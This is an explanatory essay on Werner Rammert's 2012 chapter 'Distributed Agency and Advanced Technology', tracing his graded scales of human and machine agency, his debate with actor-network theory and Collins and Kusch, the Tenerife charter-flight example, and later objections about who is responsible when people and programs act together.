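# Werner Rammert's "Distributed Agency and Advanced Technology" (2012)

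## The chapter, the book and the question they address

"Distributed Agency and Advanced Technology, Or: How to Analyze Constellations of Collective Inter-Agency" is a chapter by the German sociologist Werner Rammert, published in 2012 in an edited volume on collective action. It belongs to the sociology of technology, which studies how people make technical things and live with them. The chapter is about a kind of event that has become ordinary, in which people, machines and computer programs bring something about together and none of them does the whole job. For example, a traveller asks for a cheap trip, and a program searches the databases, books the seat and pays the bill. Sociologists have usually said that the traveller booked the trip and treated the program as a tool. Rammert thinks this answer leaves out too much of what happened.

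Rammert uses "agency" in a deliberately broad sense. In *Where the action is* (2008), he looks for a concept that covers every activity contributing to an action, whoever or whatever performs that activity. Agency is distributed when many people, machines and programs each contribute a part. A constellation is the particular mix of these contributors and the way they connect, and "inter-agency" covers relations between acting units of any kind. "Advanced technology" here means systems that sense, compute, communicate and choose among options. The typical example is the software agent, a program that chooses its own steps in carrying out a task someone has delegated to it, much as a business agent serves an owner's aims without step-by-step orders.

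Rammert came to the subject through philosophy and computer science. In an English-language essay, Rammert (1999), in *Technology and Media*, he complained that each school of thought about technology emphasizes one feature and neglects the rest. Writers who stress the human toolmaker, for instance, underrate the resistance of materials. At the Technical University of Berlin he worked in "socionics", a collaboration in which sociologists and programmers use social mechanisms such as markets, trust and negotiation to design groups of software agents. The Berlin working papers of those years include a simulation of hospital appointment scheduling in which people and a system of many agents had to reach agreement. Rammert therefore has actual prototypes in mind when he writes about programs that cooperate.

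The 2012 volume, *Agency without Actors*, had a wider range. Its editors, Passoth, Peuker and Schillmeier, arranged twelve contributions, including their own introduction, in three parts. All three worked at German universities and partly in science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another. According to the abstract, the book's question is whether non-humans are active and, if so, "how and in what different ways". The first part, "Events, Suggestions, Accounts", is the most philosophical, with chapters on Kant and on whether humans and non-humans can be distinguished at all. Rammert's chapter opens the second part, "Contribution, Distribution, Failures", and is followed by Cornelius Schubert on medical work, Jacques Roux on contribution as a democratic idea and John Law on failures. The third part, "Interaction, Partnership,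 Organization", covers organisations, water quality and horses.

Technology scholars had been arguing over the editors' question for years. According to Brey (2005), their literature was full of cases in which artifacts seemed to act, by prescribing behaviour or constraining political arrangements, yet many of these scholars were social constructivists. They held that an artifact's alleged properties come down to what social groups do and how they interpret it, which leaves nothing for the artifact itself to do.

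### People act, machines function

*Technik und Handeln* (2002), by Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, sums up the older sociological position as the view that humans act while machines merely function. Action, on this view, is behaviour that a conscious person intends. The best argument for it is that a machine can take over the effect of an action without taking over everything else that acting involves. A cash machine pays out the notes a bank clerk used to pay out, but taking over that task does not enable it to weigh alternatives, pursue a purpose or understand why the customer looks worried. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer grant the general point. The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch built a theory on it, which holds that machines can imitate only those actions that people already carry out in the same way every time, because copying the behaviour is then enough. Some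 thinkers also have a political reason for restricting action to humans. According to Crowley's *Accidental Agents*, they hold that only a uniquely human, sovereign will can guarantee effective political action.

By contrast, actor-network theory (ANT), the approach of Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law, describes humans and non-humans in the same terms. Under this rule, which its adherents call symmetry, the observer should not decide in advance that people are the source of action and things merely its object. The best argument for symmetry is that a thing can substitute for a person. In Latour's well-known example, an automatic door-closer does the work of a porter. He advises finding out what a non-human does by imagining what others "would have to do were this character not present". If the device shapes who passes through the door just as the porter did, an observer who calls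 the porter's work action and the device's work mere operation is making a distinction that their effects don't support. People do not always meet a higher standard than devices either, since much of what counts as human action is routine or strict rule-following.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer criticize both camps for using concepts that settle the answer before any observation. The criticism is sound against Collins and Kusch, whose conclusion that machines cannot act in the full sense follows directly from their premise that "machines can merely behave". It is weaker against ANT. Callon and Latour say explicitly that they want to make technical agency observable, not to decree it, and the evidence against them is mostly an impression, drawn from their case studies, that the theory forced the result.

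A more serious objection concerns "actant", ANT's word for an acting unit. Rammert (2002), in *Technik als verteilte Aktion*, points out that the term covers anything that can correctly be the subject of a sentence. Both a hammer and a program that plans a route are therefore actants. Rammert wants to know whether technology has become more capable of action over time, and the concept in this form gives him no way to ask that. He adds that ANT follows the structure of alliances between actants but neglects the interactions that produce and change those alliances.

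Rammert therefore takes a middle position. Like Latour, he refuses to sort people and things into separate worlds beforehand, but he and Schulz-Schaeffer disagree with Latour in that they "insist on levels and degrees of agency", on a scale that runs from causing an effect, through being able to do otherwise, to intention. If causing an effect already counts as the lowest level of agency, then non-humans have agency by definition, and Rammert too has settled part of the editors' question before observing anything. He leaves only the second half, the "how", open to observation. He seems comfortable with that, and says that for simple tools and machines, talk of agency yields no new insight and the vocabulary of mechanics is sufficient.

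### What pragmatism offers

To maintain his middle position, Rammert needs a way to identify action without starting from the nature of the actor. He takes it from American pragmatism, the tradition of John Dewey and George Herbert Mead, and particularly from its idea that the meaning of an act lies in the responses that follow it.

Rammert illustrates this with a wink. If one person winks, another winks back, and the first winks again and laughs, the opening wink was flirting. If the first person looks away at the end instead, it was still flirting, though the interest has gone. But if the second person looks away in embarrassment and the first then does the same, the wink looks like a nervous twitch that nobody wants to mention. The eyelid moves the same way in each case. An observer has to wait for two further acts to know what the first one was, but doesn't need to know what either person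 is thinking.

The example involves only people, so extending the method to machines requires a further argument, which Rammert finds in a lesser-known part of Mead's work. Mead thought that children first learn to take the role of a mother or sister in play, and then take the role of physical things to work out what is heavy, what bends and what moves unexpectedly. If he is right, dealing with objects is part of social learning from early on. This is a plausible account of why people treat things as counterparts, but it does not show that things respond as people do, and Rammert does not claim that they do.

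The other model is Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a questioner, reading typed answers, can tell the computer from the human. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer treat action the same way. They ask when and how people ascribe action to something and recognise it as a possible bearer of action, and drop the metaphysical question of whether machines can act at all.

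People ascribe agency very freely. In experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, which Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer recount, people played a competitive game with two computers that behaved identically. Players found the computer marked with a symbol as belonging to their own team more helpful. People also judged a computer more gently when they had to give their verdict to that same computer. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's key words into questions, and some people treated it as a partner even though they knew what it was. If ascription alone made an agent, almost anything could be one. Rammert therefore considers both what a technical system observably does and how people respond to it. These can support different conclusions about whether the system is an agent, and pragmatism by itself gives no rule for deciding between them.

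Pragmatists also judge concepts by their consequences, and Rammert (2003), in *Technik in Aktion*, uses this standard to criticise the strict division between people and technology. He argues that in practice the division means that engineers build a system first and fit people to it afterwards, while social scientists only criticise the results. He wants engineers and social scientists to decide together, from the start, which activities should go to people and which to machines.

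### From the German papers to the 2012 chapter

The argument took about ten years to reach its 2012 form. *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action") appeared in a collection that Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer edited under the title "Can Machines Act?". It contributed the graded concept of action and a map of existing views. The map sorts these views by three distinctions: whether technical agency is something people ascribe or a property they can observe, whether a writer describes such agency or tries to construct it, and whether the claim covers every technology or only advanced ones. Sociologists had studied what technology does to society, and later how society shapes technology. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer proposed instead to compare whole mixtures of the technical and the social with one another.

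Rammert gave a lecture in Cottbus in July 2002 that became *Technik als verteilte Aktion* ("Technology as Distributed Action"), which makes distribution the central idea. One of his starting points was a newspaper report that European aircraft builders were turning from the self-contained combat aircraft to networks of satellites, aircraft and ground stations. He argued that such a network no longer has the neat division of labour of a single machine, and that its designers have to allot activities to people, devices and programs from the outset. The lecture also contains an early version of his best-known example, the question of who flies an airliner. Rammert cautions that a new interpretation of technology does not by itself show whether the technology has changed or only the way of looking at it.

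*Technik in Aktion* ("Technology in Action"), a year later, answers that caveat by arguing both points. Rammert maintains that technical objects really have changed, since they can do more on their own and interact more closely with their users. He also argues that, regardless of this change, researchers who study mixtures of people and machines need a framework that does not presuppose the boundary between them. His evidence for the change consists of examples, not measurements, and includes service robots that plan their own route and football-playing robots that pass the ball. The paper's main addition is autonomy, which Rammert treats as a matter of degree instead of a choice between free humans and determined machines. He also suggests that it is better to compare people using books and indexes with people using computers, the internet and databases than to compare man with machine.

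*Where the action is* brought the argument into English in 2008, both as a Berlin working paper and as a chapter in the collection *Paradoxes of Interactivity*. Rammert now had a general vocabulary of inter-agency, with separate terms for relations among people, among technical objects, and between the two. In his revised scale of technical activity, the loosely coupled way of working together that the German papers had described as "fragmental and interactive" distribution became "framed interactivity". He also limited the concept of distributed agency more firmly than before, recommending it only for advanced technologies and established mixtures of people, machines and programs, not for simple cases such as a person using a hammer.

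The title of the 2012 chapter takes up the 2008 paper's language of constellations, inter-agency and a collective made of unlike members, and the words "How to Analyze" suggest a focus on method. The chapter itself was not available to read, so the argument is reconstructed here from the 2008 paper, and the chapter may revise it. Details credited to 2008 should not be taken as the chapter's wording or content. Rammert continued to work on the theme, including in a 2025 book, *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology*.

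## Levels of agency in people and machines

Rammert argues for grading agency because a strict definition of action can hide differences between machines. If action requires intention or reflection, and only humans have these, then anyone who says that a program "acts" is using a metaphor or making a category mistake. Rammert accepts that this follows, but he objects in *Where the action is* that researchers who adopt the definition can no longer register changes in machines, since a hammer and a program that revises its own plans both count as things that do not act. He thinks the changes have been large. Machines have gained their own drive, do more without an operator, sense their surroundings, and run on programs instead of fixed wiring. They have also begun to communicate. Workers used to watch a machine to learn its state, but now the machine, and sometimes the product itself, transmits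 its state and position by cable or radio tag.

People often act without much thought. A bank clerk who hands over five 100-euro notes is usually following a routine, and some behaviour has no conscious intention. According to Rammert, people start to reflect when something goes wrong, and then look for other ways to proceed or consider whether what they are doing is right. Some programs do more than repeat a fixed sequence. The software agents he describes choose among several activities, adjust to the individual user and use earlier cases to change their behaviour.

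Rammert concludes that researchers should classify activity by what they observe, whatever performs it. This is advice about method and doesn't imply that people and machines act in the same way; he denies that they do. Someone could accept all his premises and still reserve the word "action" for people, using separate terms for clever machines. But a shared scale lets a researcher find out how much a clerk and a machine differ on a given occasion, instead of assuming the difference from the start.

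### Five steps for technical objects

Rammert offers two scales. The simpler one covers technical objects only, and ranks them by how they perform, not by what they are for.

| Step | How the object behaves | Examples | A brake at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | All its movement comes from outside | Hammer, punched card | A simple mechanical brake |
| Semi-active | It does one thing by itself | Machine tool, record player | A brake with a small motor |
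| Reactive | It adjusts through feedback | Adaptive heating system | A brake with a measuring instrument that feeds back |
| Proactive | Its programs start activity themselves | Car stabilisation, help agent | A brake that monitors conditions and starts braking |
| Cooperative | Its separate parts coordinate themselves | Mobile robots, smart home | Brakes on different wheels that communicate |

Every version of the brake slows the train, so its level of agency can't be inferred from its function. On high-speed trains such as the German ICE and the French TGV, the brake system monitors conditions inside and outside the train, computes the critical values and begins to brake on its own. If the brakes on different wheels also exchange information, the observer has to describe the whole group instead of a single brake. An object's level of agency therefore depends on how precisely the observer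 describes it and where they draw its boundary. Rammert admits that this makes typical examples hard to find.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer use a car brake to show what such a change means for the user. When the driver presses the pedal, an on-board computer takes only hundredths of a second to compare the car's speed, its weight and the friction at all four wheels. It then replaces the driver's command with one that should prevent a skid, so the driver's pressure on the pedal becomes one of several inputs that determine how the car brakes.

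Rammert finds mechanical language sufficient for simple devices, which take up the first two "or even three" steps of his scale. For him, talk of agency makes sense "then and only then" when parts can behave in more than one way, when interaction changes their behaviour, and when some of them look for new information to decide what to do. These conditions exclude about half of his scale. His hesitation over the third step matters because feedback devices are very common, and he gives no test for deciding which of them should be described in terms of agency.

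The steps also mix different qualities, such as starting an activity unprompted and communicating with other devices. Two simple heaters that exchange temperature readings could coordinate without either being proactive. A later framework, in *Collective Agency and Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, avoids this problem by rating activity, adaptivity and interaction separately. The 2003 version of Rammert's scale ran from passive through active, reactive and interactive to "transactive", a step for systems that reflect on their own ends and means and change them. At the time, only human teams had reached that step. In the 2008 version, mobile robots are already on the highest step, so the scale has no step for abilities that people have and these robots lack.

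### Causality, contingency and intentionality

The other scale covers people as well. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer introduced it in 2002 as a graded concept of action, and Rammert used it again in 2008. It has three levels, each with a range of degrees.

| Level | Criterion | Low degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | Having an effect | A brief disturbance | A lasting reorganisation of what others do |
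| Contingency | Being able to act differently | Choosing among a few given options | Generating new options |
| Intentionality | Words such as "goal" and "belief" serve to steer or interpret the behaviour | Others ascribe simple dispositions | A complex vocabulary of intentions guides the behaviour |

Each level adds a criterion to the one below. On the middle level, an official following a formal procedure and a program with a few "if this, then that" branches both rank low. Learning software ranks higher because it can produce options that nobody listed for it. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer call their remarks on degrees cursory and in need of more work.

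Their main example is the bank. The clerk and the cash machine are equal on the level of causality, since the customer gets the notes either way. Most customers neither see nor care which parts of a payment the staff handle and which parts the bank's computers handle. The clerk and the machine differ when a customer changes their mind and wants a smaller sum in small notes. The clerk can make the change, but the machine they describe carries on with its program. By 2008 Rammert described cash machines as more capable. They check the customer's identity and credit line, vary the number of notes, signal misuse and stop. On his criteria this puts them at the low end of contingency, since they choose among options that their designers fixed.

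The third level separates the clerk and the cash machine further, because the clerk can explain why the bank refused a payment. Still, a customer who says the machine "thinks" the account is empty is ascribing a simple disposition to it, which is a low degree of intentionality in the model. Because the levels build on each other, a hammer cannot reach the third level through a figure of speech alone. A cash machine that has a few options could, which suggests that the entry requirement for the third level is too weak.

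Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer do not apply all three levels in every case. They argue that where people care only whether a clerk's act had its effect, nobody should hold a machine to a higher standard. This is reasonable as long as nothing goes wrong. But Rammert wants to grade what he observes, and he defines contingency as the capacity to act differently, which a single performance does not reveal. On a quiet morning the clerk and the machine may do exactly the same things, although only the clerk could cope with an odd request. To observe the difference, a researcher has to wait for a disturbance or cause one.

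Rammert gives no rule for converting one scale into the other. Roughly, the passive and semi-active steps belong to causality, and the proactive and cooperative steps to contingency. Reactive devices are harder to place. A heating system that switches on or off according to the temperature selects between given options, which is the low degree of contingency, but reactive devices are also the step at which he doubts that it is useful to speak of agency. None of the five steps corresponds to intentionality, because brakes can coordinate without having anything like a goal.

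The scales can also rank the same object differently, because an object higher on the technical scale does not necessarily have more influence on what people do. A speed bump is as passive as a hammer, but for years it makes every driver on the street slow down, so its degree of causality is high. Later writers have adjusted the levels again. Schrape (2025) distinguishes five in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, drawing partly on Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer.

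### What the model takes from Giddens

The three levels are based on the work of the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who names three features of human action. A person who acts makes a difference to a state of affairs or course of events, could have acted otherwise at any point, and can usually explain the action if asked. Giddens treats these as aspects of a single concept, but Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer turn them into separate levels and acknowledge in a footnote that this goes against his intention. They think he creates a difficulty by listing the ability to explain as a feature of action while denying that action must always be intentional. Treating the features as levels removes the difficulty, because not every feature then has to matter in every situation.

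Besides rearranging the levels, Rammert changes what the third one requires. Giddens expects actors to explain their own behaviour, whereas Rammert requires only that someone, possibly an onlooker, use a vocabulary of intentions to steer or interpret it. Machines can reach the third level only because of this looser requirement.

Giddens's original criterion also undermines a figure in the 2008 paper. Rammert writes that if one counted people's activities, only five percent would qualify as actions with reflected intentions. His only source is a book by Jean-Claude Kaufmann whose German title means roughly "People who love each other get on each other's nerves". Rammert gives no data or counting method, and the result would depend heavily on what counts as one activity, since making breakfast can be counted as one or forty. He also says that much of the remainder follows practical reasons,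 which people could mostly explain if asked. By Giddens's standard, those acts already belong on the top level, so the figure does not show how much human activity falls below that level.

Rammert doesn't defend the number, but he only needs to show that people often act from routine. To support this weaker claim, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer can point to psychologists from Freud to Skinner, who described unconscious drives and reactive behaviour, and to sociologists who found that social structure arises largely from unintended results.

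### Why Latour's single level is not enough

The lowest level of the model, which includes anything that has an effect, comes from Latour. Rammert objects to using only this level and calls the result a "flattened" concept of agency. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer argue that, with a single level, actor-network theory has no terms for the difference between having an effect and being able to act differently, and so gives no way to distinguish a door-closer or a speed bump from even the simplest reactive software agent.

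Latour has a possible defence. Brey explains in *Artifacts as Social Agents* (2005) that actants have no fixed abilities at the start of the analysis, and that the analyst attributes abilities to them only after studying the whole setting. The analyst can therefore begin by describing people and machines in the same terms and still find large differences between them. In one of Brey's illustrations, a police officer and a traffic light each form a link with the road users who obey them, and the analyst describes both links in the same terms. The analyst could still report that the officer waved an ambulance through and the light did not.

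This weakens Rammert's criticism but does not remove it. Such findings would stay in separate case studies that each use different terms, and Rammert needs common terms to compare them and answer his question about change over time. The three levels provide those terms, but using them means deciding in advance which differences matter.

### Who has the intention?

On the third level, it matters who is using the vocabulary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining and predicting a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and goals. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who built on similar ideas of Dennett's, applied this even to a thermostat, which one can describe as believing that the room is too cold. Yoav Shoham, another computer scientist, found this coherent but pointless, because everyone understands how a thermostat works. He thought mental terms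 were often the most convenient for robots and people, whose workings are harder to follow. On this view, the observer uses intentions to explain and predict behaviour, and a chess program merely behaves as if it wanted to win.

Engineers build the concepts of belief, desire and intention into the programs of "belief-desire-intention" agents. Such an agent keeps a goal until the goal is reached or proves unreachable, and keeps a commitment until it has met it or the other party releases it. It can also inform other agents of its goals and take theirs into account. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer say that these programs really can act intentionally, at least in the sense that they steer and communicate their behaviour in this way, within narrow and mostly predefined limits. Intentionality at this level thus ranges from an ascription at the low end to something closer to a property of the machine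 at the high end.

A programmer could rename every "goal" in the code "variable 7" without changing what the program does. If the agent still belongs on the third level afterwards, that is because of the variable's role in the program, not its name. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer give examples of such roles but no general test for them.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's broader reply is that human intentions are ascribed too. People infer one another's intentions from outward signs, and the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in 1940 that motives are terms for interpreting conduct, not fixed elements inside a person. Who counts as an actor has also changed over time, for instance when the law extended legal capacity from human beings to associations and companies. They conclude that the difference between a property and an ascription depends on how settled the convention is, because an ascription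 everybody agrees on looks like an observed fact.

This is a good explanation of why people argue about robots and not about bank clerks. But it does not show that any ascription is correct, and hearing that most people talk as if a program has intentions will not persuade someone who doubts it. Causal effects, by contrast, do not depend on what people believe. In Brey's example, a bus ten feet high cannot pass under a nine-foot bridge. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer say they are concerned with differences in mental capacity only as far as these affect how people apply the vocabulary. That is enough for a study of how people treat machines, but it leaves open whether the machines have intentions.

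### The objection from Collins and Kusch

Collins and Kusch would say that a machine has no agency. According to Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, they distinguish "mimeomorphic" actions, which are unvarying and can be imitated by machines, from "polymorphic" actions, which one has to understand in order to perform. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer respond that this distinction is too rigid to capture anything in between. A service robot that steers around people, finds a new way past an obstacle and stores the solution does more than repeat one fixed movement, even if it doesn't understand the room. Its behaviour belongs at the intermediate level of contingency.

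Collins and Kusch could respond that a flexible program is still a program, and Rammert concedes much of this in *Technik in Aktion*. He writes that computer programs remain algorithms by definition, and that machines seem relatively autonomous even though they are programmed combinations of determined systems. Nesting programs and linking them more openly only creates more possible paths. For a machine, then, "being able to act differently" means only that it responds differently to different circumstances and that observers find it hard to predict. This unpredictability depends partly on the observer, since a computer game character that surprises the player may not surprise its programmer.

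The distinction between people and machines therefore still holds when agency is divided into levels, but it applies to fewer questions. Degrees of contingency are a better guide to how flexible a machine is. The distinction still matters for questions of understanding, because nothing at the level of contingency shows that a machine understands what it is doing. Rammert accepts that the third level, intentionality, belongs only to humans as long as people define it as something only conscious humans have. He doesn't argue for a different definition, but proposes studying when people use the language of intention to describe one another and machines.

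## Analysing an action shared by people, machines and programs

The two scales grade each contributor separately, but an action such as booking a trip also depends on how the contributors respond to one another. Rammert divides these relations into three kinds. Interaction is between people, as when a pilot and a flight controller talk by radio. Intra-activity is between technical objects, as when a navigation system passes a position to an autopilot. Interactivity is between people and technical objects, as when the pilot responds to a warning on a display. In the German papers, Rammert still used "interaction" for relations between machines as well, so the word's meaning varies between the texts.

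Sociologists have mostly studied interaction without including objects, while engineers and psychologists have studied the interface between user and machine. Intra-activity, the activity among a device's parts, often needs no attention. Researchers can ignore it if the parts do little on their own and each one rigidly drives the next. Rammert wants them to study it when the parts are flexible and loosely connected, because the user then deals with a group of cooperating programs that may learn from earlier cases.

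Relations between people and technical objects also vary in kind. In an instrumental relation, the user picks up a tool such as a hammer and relies on its fixed function. A programmable machine needs instructions before it starts. In a third kind of relation, the machine prompts the user in return, for instance to confirm that a document should be deleted. Rammert argued in 2003 that an exchange of standard questions and answers is still instrumental, and that the relation changes only when the system can depart from what the user expects. By that standard, the delete prompt, which he uses as an example in 2008, is still instrumental.

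### What a blinking sign means

In the winking example, an observer learned what the first wink was from the two acts that followed it. Rammert asks the same question about a sign that blinks on a computer screen. It could be a fault, a routine invitation to go on typing, or a trace of spy software. He doesn't describe the sequences that would settle it, but they are easy to supply. If the user types a letter, and it appears where the sign was and the sign moves one place along, the blinking was an invitation to type. If nothing happens, a fault is more likely.

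Spy software is harder to detect this way, because a well-made program would let the letter appear as expected while copying it in the background. The three visible acts would look the same as in the harmless case. The observer would have to study intra-activity to find out what the program is sending to other programs. Rammert could ignore what went on inside people's heads when analysing the wink, but the hidden part of a computer's activity may determine what the sign means. A researcher with access to the machine can at least inspect that part.

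### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

The main example in the 2008 paper is a charter flight that takes 240 tourists to Tenerife (200 in the paper's later pages). Rammert asks who or what is acting and lists candidates in three columns, with a question mark after every entry.

| | People | Machines | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the aircraft | Pilot, co-pilot, radio operator | Jet engine, elevator, rudder, radio equipment | Autopilot, navigation charts and system, radio signals and codes |
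| On the ground | Flight controller, tourist office | Radar unit, booking machine | Radar screening, reservation software |
| In the wider industry | Airline, aviation industry | Aviation technology, air traffic system | Research and development plans, infrastructure roadmaps |

The obvious answer is the pilot, who knows the destination, can intervene and commands the aircraft, so other people can also hold the pilot responsible. But accidents have shown that what the pilot, co-pilot and controller tell each other can decide whether two planes collide, which makes the crew, or the crew together with the people on the ground, a better candidate. The airline, however, chose the route to Tenerife and the departure time, and it needed more than 200 paying passengers. The people's column alone therefore contains four possible actors: an individual, a team, a scattered group that divides the work,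 and a company.

Engineers would start from the other columns and point out that nobody flies without lift, engines and a rudder. Rammert agrees but thinks calling these things agents explains nothing further. He considers the programs decisive. During most of the flight the autopilot, a bundle of programs, measures, computes and keeps correcting height, speed and direction. An automatic landing system sometimes even restricts the pilot's ability to intervene.

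Rammert moves from one actor to many places of agency, and supports this step with the example of Descartes, whom textbooks credit with the thought "I think, therefore I am". Descartes was in contact with other thinkers and read their papers. He needed something to write with, and dozens of printers and hundreds of professors later spread the sentence. Rammert argues that crediting a single author makes teaching simpler, but that researchers should put back what this leaves out.

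The printing example is weaker than the flight example, because the printers helped to make the thought famous, not to think it. The flight also involves two different actions, "flying the plane" and "flying the tourists to Tenerife". The tourist office contributes to the tourists' journey but hardly at all to the flying. Rammert notices this, and writes that the transport of 200 tourists is more than a pilot's act of navigation. Nobody can therefore list the contributors to an action before saying exactly which action is meant.

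Rammert next takes the mixed constellation of people, machines and programs as his unit of analysis. If a sociologist described the organisation of people around the flight and an engineer described the technical system, both accounts might be accurate, but neither would show that the landing system can limit the pilot's command. To describe the constellation, a researcher needs to know who and what takes part, how they are connected, and how much agency each has in the situation. Rammert had criticised an earlier model of "sociotechnical systems", by the engineer and philosopher Günter Ropohl, for adding human and technical subsystems together and asking mainly which human functions a machine replaces. He wanted to know how people and devices delegate tasks and coordinate while they work.

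Rammert applies this unit only to established constellations that include advanced technology. Besides the flight, he mentions a search for one piece of information across hundreds of libraries and millions of books.

Rammert calls such a constellation a collective agency. He adapts the term from "collective actor", which sociologists use for something like a company, whose many members' acts combine into a single act of the company. The members of a collective actor are all people, whereas a collective agency has members of different kinds. Early in the paper, Rammert asks why one should not treat the mixture as a special kind of collective actor, but his later term is more careful. A company has managers who can decide things in its name, while the crew, the autopilot and the radar have no common management that could do this. To call them a collective agency, Rammert need only hold that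 their activities together bring about the flight.

### Hierarchy and framed interactivity

The last of Rammert's three steps concerns how the activities fit together, since two constellations with the same members can work very differently. He contrasts two ways the activities can fit together.

| | Hierarchy | Framed interactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Division of work | Each unit has a specialised function | Units share out activities and work partly side by side |
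| Sequence | One operation after another | Parallel processes |
| Coupling | Strong: each step fixes the next | Loose: units respond to each other |
| Rules | General, fixed and programmed in advance | Flexible and specific to the situation, within a frame |

An example that Rammert used for another purpose in the 2003 paper helps explain what a frame is. He imagines a tunnel-drilling system that looks for its own way through the rock. Its sensors, motors and programs keep adjusting to one another and to the rock, but the path has to stay inside a corridor that engineers programmed beforehand, which is the frame. Groups of software agents can have even looser rules. In the systems he describes, agents swap roles and stop cooperating with partners that performed poorly for them before.

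Neither mode is better in general. Rammert draws on research on organisations, which found that hierarchy suits fixed inputs, routine work and a stable environment, as in mass production. Research departments and creative industries need a looser mode. Most modern organisations mix the two. Rammert doesn't say which mode the Tenerife flight follows, but much of his description sounds hierarchical, since the airline sets the route and the pilot has the power of command.

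Rammert's precedent for framed interactivity is Edwin Hutchins's research on navigation. Hutchins, a psychologist and ethnographer, studied how Pacific island sailors crossed long stretches of ocean without sophisticated instruments, and how a warship's navigation team got the vessel through the narrow harbour entrance at San Diego when its nautical system was damaged. He called what he found "distributed cognition" because no single person worked out the ship's position. On Rammert's account, one person looked for landmarks, another measured angles and a third drew lines on the chart, while others counted, passed on figures and corrected them. Nobody had planned this arrangement. The activities overlapped, people tried things out, and a common frame gradually became stable.

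Rammert concludes that such processes need neither planning nor functional specialisation nor hierarchy. The claim about specialisation is hard to reconcile with his own description, in which each person has a job, although at least initially nobody assigned the jobs. The claim about hierarchy also needs qualification, since a warship has a captain, and Rammert's 2002 lecture used a ship's chain of command to illustrate hierarchical order. Probably the goal came from above and the crew improvised a way of reaching it. The precedent involves people and instruments but no software agents, so it makes framed interactivity plausible for mixed constellations but does not show that programs can take part in it equally well.

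Rammert expected loosely coupled constellations to be more robust and thought they might even be safer. He relied on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that complex technical systems with rigid connections produce accidents nobody foresees. Rammert gives no accident figures for loosely coupled systems, which would also be harder to test because their parts can respond to one another in many ways.

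In 2008 Rammert wrote that framed interactivity was rarely implemented because it departs from the trusted relation of master and slave, in which one unit commands and the others execute. Today's AI systems need to be assessed afresh. Counting their agents would not settle the question, because a system with a thousand agents is still a hierarchy if one program hands out every task and collects every result. Rammert (2025) returns to the subject in *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology*, with case studies that include air traffic control and multi-agent systems.

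### A procedure for researchers

Rammert doesn't set out his method as a list of instructions, but the three steps and the test of the three acts can be put in a workable order:

1. Name the action, and say when it starts and ends.
2. List the people, machines and programs that contribute to it, without deciding in advance which of them is the actor.
3. Follow what they do in sequences of at least three acts, and note whether each relation is interaction, intra-activity or interactivity.
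4. Grade each contributor's agency on that occasion, using the gradual model.
5. Work out how the activities are coupled, which rules apply, and who set the frame.
6. Repeat the study on another occasion, if possible one on which something goes wrong.

A study of the Tenerife flight might examine only the landing. The researcher would record a controller's instruction, the pilot's entry into the flight computer and the correction that follows, then do the same for a landing that the pilot flies by hand. Comparing the two records would show which activities had moved from the pilot to the programs, and whether the pilot had gained new ones, such as monitoring. Intra-activity is likely to be the hardest part to study, because a researcher can watch a cockpit but needs data logs, and help from someone who can read them, to see what the programs exchange.

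### Where does a constellation end?

Rammert's list runs from the rudder to the plans of the aviation industry, and it could easily be longer. It omits the passengers, whose fares the flight depends on, and the mechanics and flight instructors, whose work Rammert counted as part of the action in 2002. If the unit of analysis can include almost anything, it gives little guidance on what to study.

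The 2002 lecture offers a partial reply. Rammert says there that human actions are always part of a stream of actions. Over time, and in particular social situations, people single out some of these actions, name them and attribute them to somebody. An airline, an insurer and a holidaymaker will divide the stream in different places, and a researcher can study how they do it. This explains well how actions come to have boundaries, but the researcher must still decide when to stop collecting data.

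One solution is to define the constellation by the research question. A contributor belongs to it if changing what that contributor did would have changed the result the researcher wants to explain. To explain why a plane landed late, the researcher would include the controller and the autopilot and treat the infrastructure roadmap as background. The roadmap would belong in an explanation of why there are charter flights to Tenerife at all, where the rudder hardly matters. The same flight then has several constellations, which is not a problem in a single case study.

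Comparisons over time are unreliable if the boundary of the action is drawn differently in each case. Rammert needs such comparisons because he maintains that technology has become more active. If a study of a 1960s flight covers only the cockpit, and a study of a recent flight also includes radar and reservation software, technical agency will seem to have grown even if nothing in the cockpit has changed. A fair comparison needs the same boundary for both flights, but Rammert analyses only one flight.

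### Who is answerable?

When many contributors bring about a result together, each can blame another if it turns out badly. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, raise this problem against theories that call computer systems agents. Their main example is a program that Amazon developed to rate job applicants and shut down after it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". They count eight candidates for responsibility when such a system does harm: the system, its users, their managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithms. They advise keeping the word "agent" for humans and calling the program a cause or a factor, because otherwise the responsible party may be excused too soon.

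Fritz and colleagues criticise the philosophers Luciano Floridi, Deborah Johnson and Peter-Paul Verbeek. They mention Rammert only in a footnote on the term "material agency", so it is unclear which of their criticisms also apply to him. Floridi counts a program as a moral agent if its activity has morally good or bad effects, and they find this notion empty because it no longer involves responsibility. Rammert makes no such claim. In 2003 he wrote that an autopilot naturally has no legal responsibility for the plane's course, and called the statement banal. Verbeek's moral agency emerges from people and technology together, and they object that nobody can then trace it back to an individual. Rammert's collective agency would face the same objection if his method did not first list the separate contributions.

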